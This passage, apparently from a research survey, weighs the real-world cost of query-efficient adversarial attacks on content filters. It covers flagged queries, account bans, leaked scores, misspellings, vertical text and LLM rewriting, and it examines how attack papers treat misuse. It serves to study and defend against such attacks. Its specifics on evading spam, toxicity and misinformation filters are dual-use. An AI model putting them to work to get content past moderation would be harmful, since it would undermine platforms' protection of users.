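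Debenedetti and colleagues instead start from the image that passes and move towards the original one step at a time. The search needs only one flagged query, because the first one shows where the label changes, but it may take up to 1,000 queries in total. The attacker can reduce that total by first moving about 32 steps at a time and then searching the last interval in single steps, which takes two flagged queries and at most about 63 queries overall.

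They tested the step-by-step version of RayS on a commercial detector of sexual images, using 200 pictures. The original attack needed 225 queries, 172 of them flagged, while the new version needed 311, 79 of them flagged. The new version uses 38% more queries, the usual measure of cost, but by their formula it is cheaper once a flagged query costs about twice as much as one that passes. From the published rules of Facebook and Twitter, they estimated that a flagged query actually costs 1,000 to 10,000 times as much.

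Debenedetti and colleagues also calculated that the attacker would need about 12 accounts instead of 25, based on Meta's policy of restricting an account after seven violations. Both figures are probably too high, because that restriction lasts only one day and a patient attacker could wait. They are also calculated rather than observed, since the detector tested was a paid service that did not penalise flagged images.

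Avoiding flagged queries can make an attack more expensive overall. One of their other attacks reduced flagged queries by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8 but increased the number of queries that passed by a factor of 350 to 1,400. In *Rewriting the Budget*, Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025) estimated the possible effect on X, where an account can make 2,400 posts a day. They assumed X suspends an account after ten violations. An attack with 100 flagged queries and a million others would then use up ten accounts through violations and about 400 through the daily limit. The second figure assumes the attacker opens a new account whenever one reaches its limit, instead of waiting until the next day.

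Their method adjusts the search to the ratio of the two costs. If a flagged query costs nine times as much as one that passes, the attacker tests a point a tenth of the way towards the original image instead of halfway. This and a similar change to another part of the attack improved on earlier attacks by up to 40% in some settings.

Both studies used images, and their methods don't carry over directly to text, because there is no series of 1,000 small steps between two wordings. The distinction between flagged queries and others still applies. Word-by-word attacks that use confidence scores start from a text that the classifier flags and stop as soon as a version passes. Debenedetti and colleagues point out that score-based attacks on images likewise send only flagged queries. Greedy selection therefore has nearly as many flagged queries as total queries. BinarySelect may have slightly fewer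 flagged queries than its total, since a message with half its words missing will sometimes pass.

Hard-label attacks on text are harder to judge. LBA, for example, uses most of its queries to repair a text that already passes, and some of these queries pass while others are flagged. A total of 400 queries could therefore include 50 violations or 300. An attack with a higher total might even use fewer accounts, but the total alone isn't enough to tell.

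### Computing and skill

When attackers replace queries with computing, the query count makes the attack look cheaper than it is. *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines* (Bethany, Choo and colleagues, 2026), for example, describes an attack on systems that look up evidence about a political claim and then judge it true or false. One language model rewrites the whole claim, and a second uses the failed attempts to improve the instructions for the next one. The attack receives only the verdict and may submit at most ten versions of each claim.

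The attack by Bethany and colleagues succeeded on 20 to 40% of claims against three modern systems, which means at most 25 to 50 queries per success, far fewer than BinarySelect's 546. But they also paid 30 to 50 cents per claim for the language models, or roughly 75 cents to $1.25 per success against the weakest of the three systems and $1.50 to $2.50 against the strongest. At a dollar per thousand, BinarySelect's 546 queries cost less, at 55 cents, though a cheap enough language model would reverse that. The two attacks had different targets and tasks, so the comparison doesn't show that either is cheaper in general, but it does show that the order can change when one counts money instead of queries.

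Most of the success in this experiment came from the language model's ability to rephrase a sentence, not from learning from the target's answers. When the attack kept its instructions fixed and submitted up to ten rewrites, it still succeeded on 15 to 36% of claims. An attacker can now buy that ability to rephrase for less than a dollar.

Four older word- and character-level attacks succeeded on at most 3.9% of claims against the same three systems. Bethany and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is uneven. The older attacks need confidence scores, which the targets didn't provide, so the attacks had to query a substitute model. Still, an attacker facing such a system would have the same difficulty, and ranking words more efficiently would not remove it.

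Adapting a published attack to a real service also takes skill. Debenedetti and colleagues note that many image attacks need considerable changes before they work on a real system. The attacks they studied search in steps much smaller than the smallest difference that an ordinary image file can record. For text attacks, less skill is needed because code is public. Bethany and colleagues ran all four older attacks from TextAttack, a free software library. Someone who can use such a library may find it easier to run a wasteful attack overnight than to implement an efficient one.

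### Checking the meaning

A text that gets past the filter is useless if it no longer conveys the message. If a share *m* of the successful texts still does, the formula becomes

expected queries per usable success = *q* / (*p* · *m*)

If *m* is the rate at which volunteers recovered the sentiment of LBA's altered texts (90.6% for long film reviews and 70.4% for short ones), the cost rises by about 10% for long reviews and 42% for short ones. The 42% is probably too high, because short reviews can confuse readers even when unaltered. But two attacks with the same query count can differ in *m* as much as these two rates do, and a 19% saving would not make up for that.

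Finding the usable texts also takes work. An average IMDB review takes about a minute to read. At an assumed wage of 12 dollars an hour, that minute costs 20 cents, more than the 13 cents BinarySelect saved in query fees.

Automatic checks are cheaper but less reliable. Bethany and colleagues accepted a rewrite only if it passed two similarity scores and two checks by language models, one for meaning and one for readability. Three people judged 200 pairs of texts to help set the thresholds for the scores. They agreed only moderately about whether the meaning was the same (0.61, where 1 is perfect agreement), and nobody judged the attack's final texts.

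This leaves some doubt about the 20 to 40%. Successful rewrites often added words such as "might", "reportedly" and "potentially". Bethany and colleagues regard these as changes of style, but they can also change whether a claim is true. "The senator reportedly took a bribe" can be true when "the senator took a bribe" is false. In such cases the system may have judged the new claim correctly.

How much this matters depends on what the attacker wants. Somebody spreading a rumour may be happy with "reportedly", and a spammer can accept clumsy wording as long as the reader understands the offer and the link works. Their *m* is therefore higher than a researcher would allow, which lowers their cost per usable text.

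### Using one search many times

The calculations so far assume a complete search for each success. If the attacker can post the same successful text many times, the queries are spread over all the copies. With 1,000 copies, greedy selection takes 0.68 queries per post and BinarySelect 0.55, so the difference hardly matters. Lowd and Meek's spammer, with 100,000 queries for 10 million messages, would need only one query per hundred messages.

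An attacker can also reuse part of the search on different texts. In *Improved and Efficient Text Adversarial Attacks Using Target Information*, Hossam, Le and colleagues (2021) trained their own model to rank the words of any text, partly because many queries can arouse suspicion. In one version, they first asked the target to classify 5,000 IMDB reviews and trained the model on the answers. Against one classifier, this reduced the average number of queries per attack from 402.5 to 382.6. At one query per training review, the attacker would have to attack about 250 texts to save the 5,000 queries used for training. Against another classifier, the average rose from 440.2 to 444.4, so the training saved no queries.

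Hossam and colleagues mention this overhead and suggest that it matters less as the number of attacks grows. That is true if the method saves queries at all, but a published average per text normally leaves out the initial queries. Someone who wants to get a dozen posts past a filter would need fewer queries in total without the training, even though the trained method has the lower published average.

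Reuse works only while the filter keeps accepting the text. If the operator blocks the wording after ten copies, the number of queries per post rises to 68 with greedy selection and 55 with BinarySelect. An attacker who has to find new wordings that often would have good reason to want a more efficient search.

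## Do the results carry over to filters in use, and do attackers use such methods?

Researchers usually test text attacks on a single model on their own computer. The model immediately returns a confidence score for each text and doesn't change during the test, and the researchers can query it as often as they like. Large services work differently. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) describes Facebook's spam detection as a series of layers, all of which a spammer has to get past. Each layer combines machine learning with other techniques. The first layers are meant to stop large-scale attacks, including those that depend on many queries. Deep learning, which most published attacks target, is most useful in the last layer, which few events reach.

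A word-by-word search submits hundreds of nearly identical texts, and the first layers of filtering are meant to stop that kind of bulk activity. This makes it hard for an attacker even to reach the model whose weaknesses the papers describe.

### What an attacker can learn from a live filter

Most of the methods for saving queries need the classifier's confidence scores, which live filters rarely show. Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion (2023), in *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment*, tested attacks on misinformation classifiers with visible scores and unlimited queries. They concede that no attacker currently has such access, because platforms reveal almost nothing about their automatic moderation. Hiding the scores makes attacks harder, but hard-label attacks such as LBA still work.

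Filters can also leak their scores. In 2019 the security researchers Will Pearce and Nick Landers noticed that Proofpoint, a commercial mail filter, wrote its scores into the headers of the messages it processed. They trained their own copy of the model on these scores and used it to find wordings that the real filter would score more favourably. The public register of software vulnerabilities lists the weakness as CVE-2019-20634. This is the closest known case to the laboratory setting, but the attackers were researchers who reported what they found.

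On many services the attacker doesn't get a clear verdict. Facebook's system doesn't give its result immediately, and the result depends on several layers. Suppose a spammer replaces "free" with "complimentary" and the message still disappears. The new word may be no better than the old one, or the service may have blocked the account for sending thirty similar messages in an hour. The published attacks assume that every response depends only on the words, so a few blocks for other reasons can lead the attacker to change the wrong word. The attacker can check by repeating each query from a fresh account, but that multiplies the number of queries and accounts needed.

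Signals about the sender therefore make it harder to search for wordings that get past the filter, but they may also make that search unnecessary. If a service trusts old accounts with a clean record, a spammer may do better to buy one than to look for synonyms.

Retraining hinders only some attackers. Przybyła and colleagues expect a social network to update its model often to keep up with current topics. If an attacker spreads a search over two weeks to stay under a daily limit, the scores from the first week may no longer apply by the second, but an attacker who finds a wording in an hour and posts it once won't be affected.

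The effect of human review depends on which texts the moderators read. If they read only what the classifier flags, they never see an altered text that passes, and the review does not hinder the attacker. It hinders the attacker more if readers can report posts or if moderators also check a sample of the posts that passed. Przybyła and colleagues advise against relying on a classifier's output alone. They suggest using it to decide which texts people should look at first, since people can easily spot many of the alterations. A successful attack would then only move a text down the queue, though on a busy platform moderators may never get to it.

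A live filter can also clean up a text before classifying it, which many test classifiers don't do. In *Perturbations in the Wild*, Le, Lee and colleagues (2022) tested VIPER, an attack that replaces letters with accented versions. It succeeded on 99 to 100% of toxic comments, hate speech and bullying messages against a classifier built on RoBERTa. When they added a step that removes the accents, the success rate fell to between 5 and 17%.

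### When a language model does the moderating

Google's Perspective, which scores how toxic a comment is, has long been the live service most like a test classifier. Websites use it for moderation, and researchers can query the same service and see its scores. Le and colleagues report that their own attack, which uses misspellings collected from real comments, lowered Perspective's precision to 12%. (Precision is normally the share of flagged texts that deserve the flag.)

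Perspective API will run until 31 December 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, and its operators handled requests for access or larger quotas only until February. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, describe it as the de facto standard for automatically measuring toxicity in research. After it closes, nobody will be able to repeat the old attacks on it to see whether they still work.

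Some forums are replacing Perspective API with general language models. In the support thread *Discourse Google Perspective API*, users of the forum software Discourse discuss its closure, and one recommends a feature that uses a language model to sort posts and can be adapted to each community. Two forums can then use the same model with different instructions. This should make attacks harder, because a wording that passes on one forum may fail on another. Paul Graham expected the same benefit from personal spam filters in 2002. But an attacker can practise on the same model with guessed instructions, whereas spammers had no similar way to practise on a stranger's personal filter.

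It is less clear whether language models are inherently harder to fool. Przybyła and colleagues trained two versions of Gemma, an open language model from Google, to classify misinformation, and compared them with BERT. They scored each attack from 0 to 1 by multiplying three figures for every text: whether the classification changed (1 or 0), how similar the meaning remained, and how similar the spelling remained. A high score means the attack often succeeds with small changes.

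The table shows the score of the best attack on each classifier when the attacker wants to make non-credible text pass as credible.

| What the classifier looks for | BERT | Gemma, 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperpartisan news | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| Propaganda | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| False claims | 0.41 | 0.52 |
| Rumours | 0.39 | 0.44 |

The larger model was easier to attack than BERT on three of the four tasks, although it classified unaltered texts more accurately on three of the four. On hyperpartisan news it was much harder to attack, and the best attack needed 2,313 queries per article instead of 754. So replacing BERT with a larger model doesn't reliably make a filter safer, and a forum can't judge a filter's safety from its accuracy on ordinary posts.

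These versions of Gemma date from 2024, and Przybyła and colleagues trained them for a single task. A current chat model that follows written moderation rules may behave differently, though LBA fooled GPT-4o on half of the Yelp reviews. *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation* reported in 2024 that a few thousand free requests were enough to mislead a commercial moderation service.

### Tests on misinformation and spam

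Most attacks on film reviews provide little evidence about content that a platform would want to block. Przybyła and colleagues therefore ran eight published attacks on about 400 texts from each of four collections closer to a moderator's work: articles from partisan news sites, sentences containing propaganda, claims paired with evidence from Wikipedia, and Twitter threads about events such as the attack on *Charlie Hebdo*.

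The table gives results for two word-by-word attacks, averaged over four classifiers. One is TextFooler, which appeared in earlier comparisons. The other, BERT-ATTACK, works similarly but uses BERT to generate replacements that fit the sentence. Each percentage is the share of texts for which the attack changed the classifier's label.

| Texts | BERT-ATTACK | TextFooler |
|---|---|---|
| News articles | 90%, 910 queries | 77%, 793 queries |
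| Sentences with or without propaganda | 72%, 76 queries | 72%, 62 queries |
| Claims with evidence | 83%, 153 queries | 70%, 110 queries |
| Twitter threads | 62%, 860 queries | 46%, 654 queries |

The attacks thus work about as well on political content as on reviews if the attacker has the same access. Longer texts again take many more queries. If a platform closed an account after 100 attempts, an average attack on a single sentence would fit within the limit, but one on an article would need eight to ten accounts. Przybyła and colleagues set no limit on queries because services differ so much, but they note that a limit makes attacks much harder.

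These averages include attempts to make credible texts look false, which somebody spreading rumours has no reason to do. When Przybyła and colleagues counted only rumours that the attacker wanted to pass off as credible, the best attack on BERT needed 174 queries per thread instead of 4,425, and its score rose from 0.20 to 0.39. For false claims, the same restriction raised the number of queries from 147 to 207 and lowered the score. A general success rate can therefore overstate or understate the danger.

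Przybyła and colleagues also assume in their tests that the attacker can rewrite everything the classifier reads, including other people's replies in a Twitter thread and the evidence in a fact-checking system. They defend this by pointing out that attackers can post replies from anonymous accounts and edit Wikipedia. Both are possible, but they require work that the query count leaves out.

Hotoğlu, Sen and Can (2025), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters*, trained six spam filters on public collections of email and attacked them in many ways. They used the scores of one filter, an LSTM, to choose which words to change, then applied the same changes to the others. On the Enron collection, the words they changed made up 3% of the corpus.

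Replacing the chosen words with synonyms lowered accuracy by only 0.6 to 4.5 percentage points, depending on the filter and the method of choosing words. The filter built on DistilBERT fell from 97.3% to 93.4% at worst. On IMDB reviews, a greedy attack that changed at most 15 words had cut a DistilBERT classifier's accuracy to 37.2%.

Spam filters may be less sturdy than these results suggest. Many of the chosen words had no synonym, so the messages hardly changed. Hotoğlu and colleagues also made all the replacements at once, while a word-by-word attack tests each replacement and continues until the verdict changes. They measured roughly how far an attacker gets against these filters with a word list and no further queries, which isn't very far.

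Cruder changes did much more damage. Replacing the chosen words with a marker for unknown words lowered the accuracy of both the LSTM and the DistilBERT filter to 55.4%, while the other four filters kept between 76 and 89%. Inserting random letters into the words lowered the DistilBERT filter's accuracy to 63.7%, but it turned "localhost", for example, into "loscahblhost". If a spammer did this to the words describing the offer, the message would get through, but recipients wouldn't be able to read those words.

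Hotoğlu and colleagues also added a legitimate sentence to each spam message, a later form of Lowd and Meek's good-word attack. This lowered the accuracy of five filters by between 0.1 and 7 points. The published figures for a sixth filter contradict each other. Only about half of the test messages were spam, so the seven-point drop means that the weakest of the five filters let through roughly an extra one in six spam messages. This attack is more plausible than those that mangle words, because it leaves the spammer's whole sales pitch intact.

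The filters in this experiment had less information than a live mail filter. Hotoğlu and colleagues removed all links, numbers and punctuation before training, so the filters judged only the remaining words. They acknowledge that the collections are old, and that scoring every word with separate queries is impractical for an attacker who has limited access and wants to avoid notice. Their accuracy figures are therefore useful for comparing kinds of alteration, but not for estimating how much spam would reach an inbox.

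### Does the altered text still do its job?

An attack can change most verdicts with few queries and still fail because it doesn't preserve the text's meaning. SCPN, one of the attacks that Przybyła and colleagues tested, rewrites a whole text without using the classifier's scores. On news articles it changed the verdict in 82% of cases with about 12 queries, while BERT-ATTACK needed 910 to reach 90%. But SCPN's rewritten articles scored 0.09 for similarity of meaning on a scale from 0 to 1, and its combined score was 0.00.

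Less extreme cases are harder to recognise automatically, so Przybyła and colleagues read 80 altered texts, the 20 with the highest combined score from each collection. They judged that 66 of them (82.5%) still served their original purpose. The proportion would probably be lower in a random sample, because these were the best results of a strong attack on the weakest of the four classifiers.

The meaning changed substantially in eight of the 20 Twitter threads and five of the 20 claims, but in only one news article and none of the propaganda sentences. An article repeats its message many times, so the attack can change a sentence that hardly matters. In a report of more than 350 words on the Syrian war, replacing "east Aleppo" with "south Aleppo" changed the classifier's verdict, but readers would still come away with the same view of the war.

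Even a small change to a factual claim can make it false. One attack took the true claim that *Hannah and Her Sisters* is an American film from 1986 and changed the year to 1987. The classifier changed its verdict from true to false, which was correct, but the experiment counted this as a successful attack. Such cases inflate an attack's success rate unless someone checks the altered claims by hand.

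Even attacks that researchers regard as good can be debatable. Przybyła and colleagues give the example of a sentence about "the hysteria of the left", in which BERT-ATTACK replaced the opening word "Despite" with "Given" after trying 26 variants. The classifier had been 94.76% confident that the sentence was propaganda, and the change made it 54.65% confident that it wasn't. "Despite" and "given" are close to opposites, so the change altered the logic of the sentence, but the sentence still calls the left hysterical and would probably still serve a propagandist's purpose.

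An insult reworded to get past a filter still has to hurt. This is a particular problem for attacks that use synonyms, since a politer word may get past the filter because it is less insulting. People who want to insult each other online keep the word and change its spelling instead.

### What people do to get past filters

Le and colleagues collected altered spellings from more than 18 million sentences written by people online. They looked for words that sound alike and differ by only a few letters, and found over 600,000 variants, such as "republikan" and "dirrrty". People can read these easily, but a classifier may treat each one as an unfamiliar word. Attacks using the variants succeeded on 71 to 93% of the texts when tested against classifiers for toxic comments, hate speech and bullying.

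Their attack still used confidence scores to choose words and spellings. The people who invented the spellings presumably had no such scores, but they knew how their readers would pronounce a word and could see from other people's comments which spellings stayed online.

Le and colleagues also checked whether the misspellings that published attacks generate occur in real comments. They had each attack produce variants of more than 3,000 offensive words and searched for them in 34 million comments on news sites. Only 7.1% of the variants from TextBugger, an attack designed to imitate human typing errors, appeared there, as did 0.27% of those from DeepWordBug, another attack that alters letters. If commenters often used these programs, more of the variants should have appeared. The evidence is weak, because sites may have deleted some comments and others may be older than the programs, but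 this is one of the few comparisons of published attacks' output with what people write.

Unusual spelling doesn't prove that somebody wanted to fool a filter, since someone who writes "democRATs" may simply want to insult Democrats. *CRYPTEXT* (2023), which describes a database of such spellings, distinguishes altered spellings in general from adversarial examples, which must also change a classifier's prediction.

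Coded words are more clearly a response to moderation. On TikTok, for instance, people write "unalive" instead of "kill" because they believe the platform hides posts containing the usual word. An automatic attack could hardly have chosen this replacement, since no dictionary of synonyms would have listed it when people started using it. It works because other users learn what it means, and newcomers can then use it without querying the filter until the operator learns it too.

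Phishers also seem to rely on familiar methods. Apruzzese and colleagues obtained data from a security company whose detector uses deep learning to recognise phishing websites. In July 2022 the detector was uncertain about some 9,000 pages, which experts had to check by hand. The vast majority were unlike anything in the detector's training data. Apruzzese and colleagues examined a small number of the others and found tricks that security specialists had known for decades. The project site of *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* has screenshots of 100 evasive pages from this study.

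Apruzzese (2022) tested 12 kinds of evasion against phishing-page detectors, including easy ones that real phishers would be likely to try. The realistic attempts worsened the detectors' performance by 3 to 10%, and some detectors were immune to the most realistic ones. Even a few percent may be enough for a phisher who can put up thousands of pages.

Attackers can rely on expertise instead of a search algorithm even when they need to limit their queries. In a 2021 contest called MLSEC, participants had to get phishing pages past a detector whose workings they couldn't see, using as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries and submitted last, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both relied only on their knowledge of the field. The winners may have saved queries by spending more time thinking, which research papers rarely account for. Apruzzese and colleagues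 reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defences in machine learning from leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Three gave a cost in money, and none measured the human work.

Spammers can now also use a language model, which requires neither expertise nor a search. Hotoğlu and colleagues had GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, write 500 spam messages and 500 legitimate ones, then tested the filters trained on Enron mail on them. Five of the six filters classified only 32 to 46% of the messages correctly, worse than chance. The sixth, DistilBERT, classified 71% correctly.

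Part of the reason is surely that the filters were trained on mail written about twenty years earlier. They also had trouble classifying the legitimate messages, which nobody had written to evade them. The experiment therefore shows that new text can defeat an outdated filter without any queries to it, but not that language models are good at evading filters that operators keep up to date. A spammer facing an outdated filter would find it easier to ask a language model for another version of a message than to work out which word to replace.

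### How much do the missing reports prove?

No publicly recorded abuse appears to have used a published query-efficient attack on text. In the Proofpoint case, researchers demonstrated an attack using leaked scores and a copy of the model. The phishers used old tricks, and the commenters changed their spelling. Apruzzese and colleagues also searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms caused by AI systems, and found no real incident that stemmed from adversarial examples.

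The title of their paper is easy to misapply to these attacks. Computing gradients requires access to a model's weights, and BinarySelect, TextFooler and LBA don't compute any, so an attacker could use all three and still fit the title. The search of the database is more relevant than the title because it covered adversarial examples of every kind.

*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on systems that detect intruders in computer networks, repeats the claim that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade detection. It cites Apruzzese and colleagues for this and adds no new evidence.

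The lack of reported attacks is weak evidence that attackers don't use these methods, because their use is hard to notice. A ransomware victim knows that something has happened, but a moderator who finds a strangely worded insult can't tell whether its author used a program or a thesaurus, or was writing in a second language. If the altered text passes the filter, the operator may never look at it. A database that depends on published reports will therefore miss nearly all such cases.

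The phishing data are somewhat better evidence, because Apruzzese and colleagues examined pages about which the detector was uncertain, and word-by-word attacks on phishing pages should produce many of these. Such attacks stop as soon as the verdict changes, which often leaves the classifier only slightly in favour of the wrong answer, as with the 54.65% in the propaganda example. Apruzzese and colleagues describe only old tricks in the pages they examined. But they looked closely at only a small part of the 9,000, all from one company and one month, and the pages were websites, not messages.

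At a research seminar on the security of machine learning in July 2022, several participants from industry who defend real systems also said that real attackers guess. They are better placed to know than academics, though they can only report on the attackers they caught. Apruzzese and colleagues were also cautious, writing "We cannot prove it (yet)" in their slides about whether real attackers compute gradients.

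All of this evidence also comes from 2022 or earlier, before attackers could easily have a language model write or adapt attack code. The observations may no longer hold if attackers didn't use published methods because they lacked the skill, but probably still hold if the reason was that guessing worked well enough.

Operators could largely determine from their own records whether attackers use such methods. A word-by-word search leaves a recognisable trace of dozens or hundreds of versions of one text, each differing from the last by a word or two. A service that stores rejected posts could count these sequences, even without knowing which program produced them. Attacks that need fewer queries leave shorter traces, and one like SEP-Attack, which submits at most ten versions, might look like a user correcting a post.

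## What do authors of attack papers say about misuse, and what do they do about it?

Researchers who publish an attack have to judge the risk of misuse before anyone has had the chance to misuse it, and many don't discuss that risk in their papers. For *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild*, Lent, Galinkin and colleagues (2025) read 80 peer-reviewed papers on the security of language technology and found that 41 didn't discuss ethics and none mentioned coordinated disclosure.

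### How 80 papers treat misuse

Lent and colleagues took the papers from the ACL Anthology, an online archive of research on language processing. They searched for "security" together with a word for a type of attack, such as "adversarial" or "backdoor", but left out "attack" and "defense" so as not to influence the results. In a backdoor attack, somebody plants a hidden trigger in a model during training. A third group of papers dealt with recovering private data from a model. Sixty of the papers date from 2019 to 2023 and 20 from 2024.

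They then coded each paper by hand. They used only the title and abstract to decide whether it was mainly about an attack, a defence or both, because they wanted to record how the authors presented their work. They counted a paper as addressing ethics if it had a section with that heading. If it did not, they read the parts where such remarks usually appear, such as the introduction and the limitations, and then searched the whole text for "ethic". They looked for mentions of misuse and disclosure in much the same way, and followed links to check whether the authors had released their code.

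| What the coders looked for | Papers out of 80 |
|---|---|
| Any discussion of ethics | 39 |
| Possible misuse of the work | about 30 (37%) |
| Dual use | 0 |
| Coordinated disclosure | 0 |
| Usable code | about 51 (64%) |

A paper would count as discussing ethics even if its ethics section dealt only with annotators' pay. At least nine of the 39 papers that discussed ethics did not mention misuse.

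These figures cover more than attacks on classifiers. Papers on adversarial examples mentioned misuse less often than papers in the other two groups, so fewer than 37% of them must have done so. Lent and colleagues estimate that the field's main conferences have published about 200 papers on security, and their sample of 80 includes 70 of these. That is good coverage, although the top results of a search sorted by relevance may not be typical of the rest.

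Lent and colleagues coded dual use separately from misuse, and their count of zero for dual use may partly reflect authors' choice of words. An author can weigh good uses against bad ones without using the term, as Ghosh and Rusert do.

The lack of coordinated disclosure is also less damning than it looks, because most of the papers attacked models such as BERT that the researchers could run themselves. Lent and colleagues argue that researchers could still report weaknesses to Google and Meta, which distribute BERT and RoBERTa. But Google could do little about a copy of BERT that somebody else trained on Yelp reviews and that changes its label when a word is replaced with a synonym. Lent and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can fix such a weakness with a few lines of code, and that retraining may cost too much.

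The silence is harder to excuse in papers that tested commercial models, because the authors could have contacted the company responsible. Some may have done so without mentioning it. Lent and colleagues give a counterexample from outside their sample, *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), in which Carlini and others state that they reported their attack to OpenAI and published only after the company had responded.

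### Why defences seem harmless to their authors

Claims that research carries no risk were more common in papers on defences. Some authors wrote that nobody was likely to misuse a defence, or even that nobody could. But one group warned that attackers might study its defence to get round it. For example, a spammer who learns how a filter corrects misspellings also learns which ones it will miss.

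In *Adversarial for Good?*, Albert, Delano and colleagues (2021) found a similar attitude in machine learning more widely. They reviewed adversarial machine learning papers from NeurIPS 2020, a large conference that asked authors for a statement on the broader impact of their work. Most authors assumed that making a system robust is good whatever the system does, and that attackers are bad and defenders good.

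These assumptions are reasonable for a spam filter, but they fail when a government uses a text classifier to find and delete criticism. The "attacker" is then a citizen who rewords a post, and a stronger defence helps the censor. Authors who always treat the attacker as the wrongdoer will overlook the misuse of defences.

### What five attack papers say

Papers on attacks that save queries, or could do so, differ a good deal in what they say about misuse. Ghosh and Rusert, having conceded that BinarySelect could help someone harass others, give four reasons for publishing it anyway:

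- They believe that the positive uses outweigh the negative ones.
- The public code lets other researchers build on the method and look for defences.
- The second stage of the attack, which replaces the chosen word with a synonym, is simple and already known.
- The method helps researchers who have little computing power.

Belde and colleagues mention two possible misuses of Hybrid Select, bypassing security systems and spreading misinformation, in half a sentence. The rest of their ethics statement is about benefits. They don't say who might misuse the method, against which kind of system, or how much it would help. They also "advocate for the responsible use" of their work, but they can't ensure it because anyone can download the code.

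Rusert (2024) devotes part of *VertAttack* to malicious use and covers it in more detail. His attack writes the words that most influence a classifier vertically, one letter per line. A person can still read them, but the classifier processes them as scattered letters. He tested the attack on 260 offensive posts. Three classifiers recognised 77 to 78% of the posts as offensive before the attack and at most 1.3% after it. When the attacker prepared the text on a different classifier from the target, the target still recognised 13 to 28%.

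In his ethics statement, Rusert accepts that VertAttack might help people put harmful texts on websites. His main argument for publishing is that people can already write words vertically by hand. He adds that nobody has collected examples of this, so researchers need a program to produce them.

Rusert also co-authored the other two papers, so the three statements show how one researcher and his colleagues have reasoned and can't represent the field. Under Lent and colleagues' coding rules, all three papers would do better than most because they discuss ethics, mention misuse and include code. Lent and colleagues recorded whether a paper discussed misuse, but not whether its reasoning was good.

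Maheshwary and colleagues, whose attack uses hashing to group similar texts, include no ethics statement in their preprint. They twice call the attack "extremely useful for real world applications", once after testing it with a limited number of queries. With 1,000 queries per text, it fooled the classifier on at least 200 more of 500 IMDB reviews than the best older method did.

They don't say what those applications are. They may mean only that real services limit queries, so an attack that uses fewer queries gives a more realistic test. But they call the person with the limited budget "the attacker", and they don't say why such a person should have a better tool.

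The main text of Guo and colleagues' paper on LBA, the attack that needs only labels, has no ethics statement either. They too describe their attack as "well-suited for real-world applications". They say such research aims to reveal weaknesses and make language models more robust, which is a version of the awareness argument. They also say low query budgets matter in practice because queries cost money and sending many similar texts increases "the risk of exposing the adversary". They thus treat making the attacker harder to notice as an advantage, without discussing whether it is desirable.

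### "Already known" and "people can do it by hand"

The contribution of Ghosh and Rusert's paper is the first stage of their attack, BinarySelect, which finds the influential word. They correctly write that the second stage, which replaces that word, is already known, but an attacker can combine BinarySelect with any replacement method. Ghosh and Rusert expect other researchers to use it with stronger ones. Belde and colleagues likewise say that their selection methods should work with TextFooler, BERT-ATTACK and PWWS, and present this as an advantage. Publishing an attack with a simple replacement step therefore does little to limit misuse.

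They could have replied that the first stage is hardly secret either. Programming students learn early to search a list by halving it, and an attacker who needed to save queries might well think of doing the same with a text. Stronger replacements may not add much, since Belde and colleagues tried words suggested by BERT and found no significant improvement. This is a better argument than the one in the ethics statement. But if attackers could easily have found the method themselves, researchers could have too, and the paper then mainly adds working code and test results, which save both groups some effort.

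Rusert's argument about writing by hand applies to the whole attack. Anyone can write a word vertically, and someone writing an insult knows which word to hide without querying a classifier. The program therefore adds almost nothing for a single forum post. It is more useful to someone with thousands of different texts, because it chooses the words and changes the layout automatically.

The lack of collected examples, which Rusert uses to justify the program, also weakens his case. If people often wrote words vertically to get past filters, somebody could have gathered examples. Perhaps nobody has looked, but the trick may also be rare, in which case publication may spread it. It might be rare because websites often remove extra spaces and line breaks, a limitation Rusert mentions. On such a site the reader sees scattered letters too, so the attack fails whether a person or a program wrote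 the text.

### Public code and defences

Ghosh and Rusert leave the search for defences to others, but Rusert tested three against VertAttack. The most successful reassembles vertical words before the text reaches the classifier. It restored accuracy on film reviews to between 83 and 88%, close to the level before the attack.

He then published a way to get round this defence by filling some of the empty space between the vertical words with random letters. When each space had a 30% chance of receiving a letter, the attacked classifiers' accuracy fell back to about 40%, even with the defence.

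The random letters seem to have made the sentiment hard for people to recognise as well as defeating the defence, so a spammer would gain little from them. The majority of three crowdworkers chose the right sentiment for only 47% of the texts with random letters, compared with 77% without them and 81% for the original reviews. Rusert concludes that people can still read the texts, because at least one of the three was right for 83% of them. But the only choices were positive and negative, so at least one of three people guessing at random would be right 87.5% of the time.

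Authors can therefore overstate the danger of their attacks as well as ignore it. In this case, overestimating the attack made the published defence look less useful than it was.

The awareness argument has a different problem when a method only saves queries. Researchers already knew that synonyms can fool a classifier. A method that finds the same synonyms with fewer queries reveals no new weakness, so publishing it does little to alert developers.

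Publishing an attack may still help defenders. They can retrain a classifier on adversarial examples, as Maheshwary and colleagues did with BERT, and more efficient attacks produce those examples with fewer queries. Operators who read the paper on BinarySelect can also watch for signs of the attack, such as a text that arrives first without one half and then without the other. Both benefits depend on somebody taking up the work, and none of the statements gives a reason to expect that anyone will.

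### Who gains access?

Ghosh and Rusert's argument about access applies to anybody with little computing power, including attackers. Code that helps a student who can't afford a powerful graphics card also helps a spammer who can't afford one. Guo and colleagues make the access argument from the attacker's point of view when they write about the cost of queries and the risk of discovery.

The researcher benefits more than the attacker, however. On IMDB reviews with ALBERT, BinarySelect saves the researcher 46% of the queries, but saves only 19% for an attacker who keeps trying until a message gets through. BinarySelect also needs confidence scores, which the researcher has but live filters usually hide. This is a good reply to the concern about misuse for BinarySelect and Hybrid Select, but not for LBA, which needs only labels.

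It remains to ask how much the cost of queries holds researchers back. Maheshwary and colleagues timed five attacks on 500 Yelp reviews, using BERT as the target:

| Attack | Running time |
|---|---|
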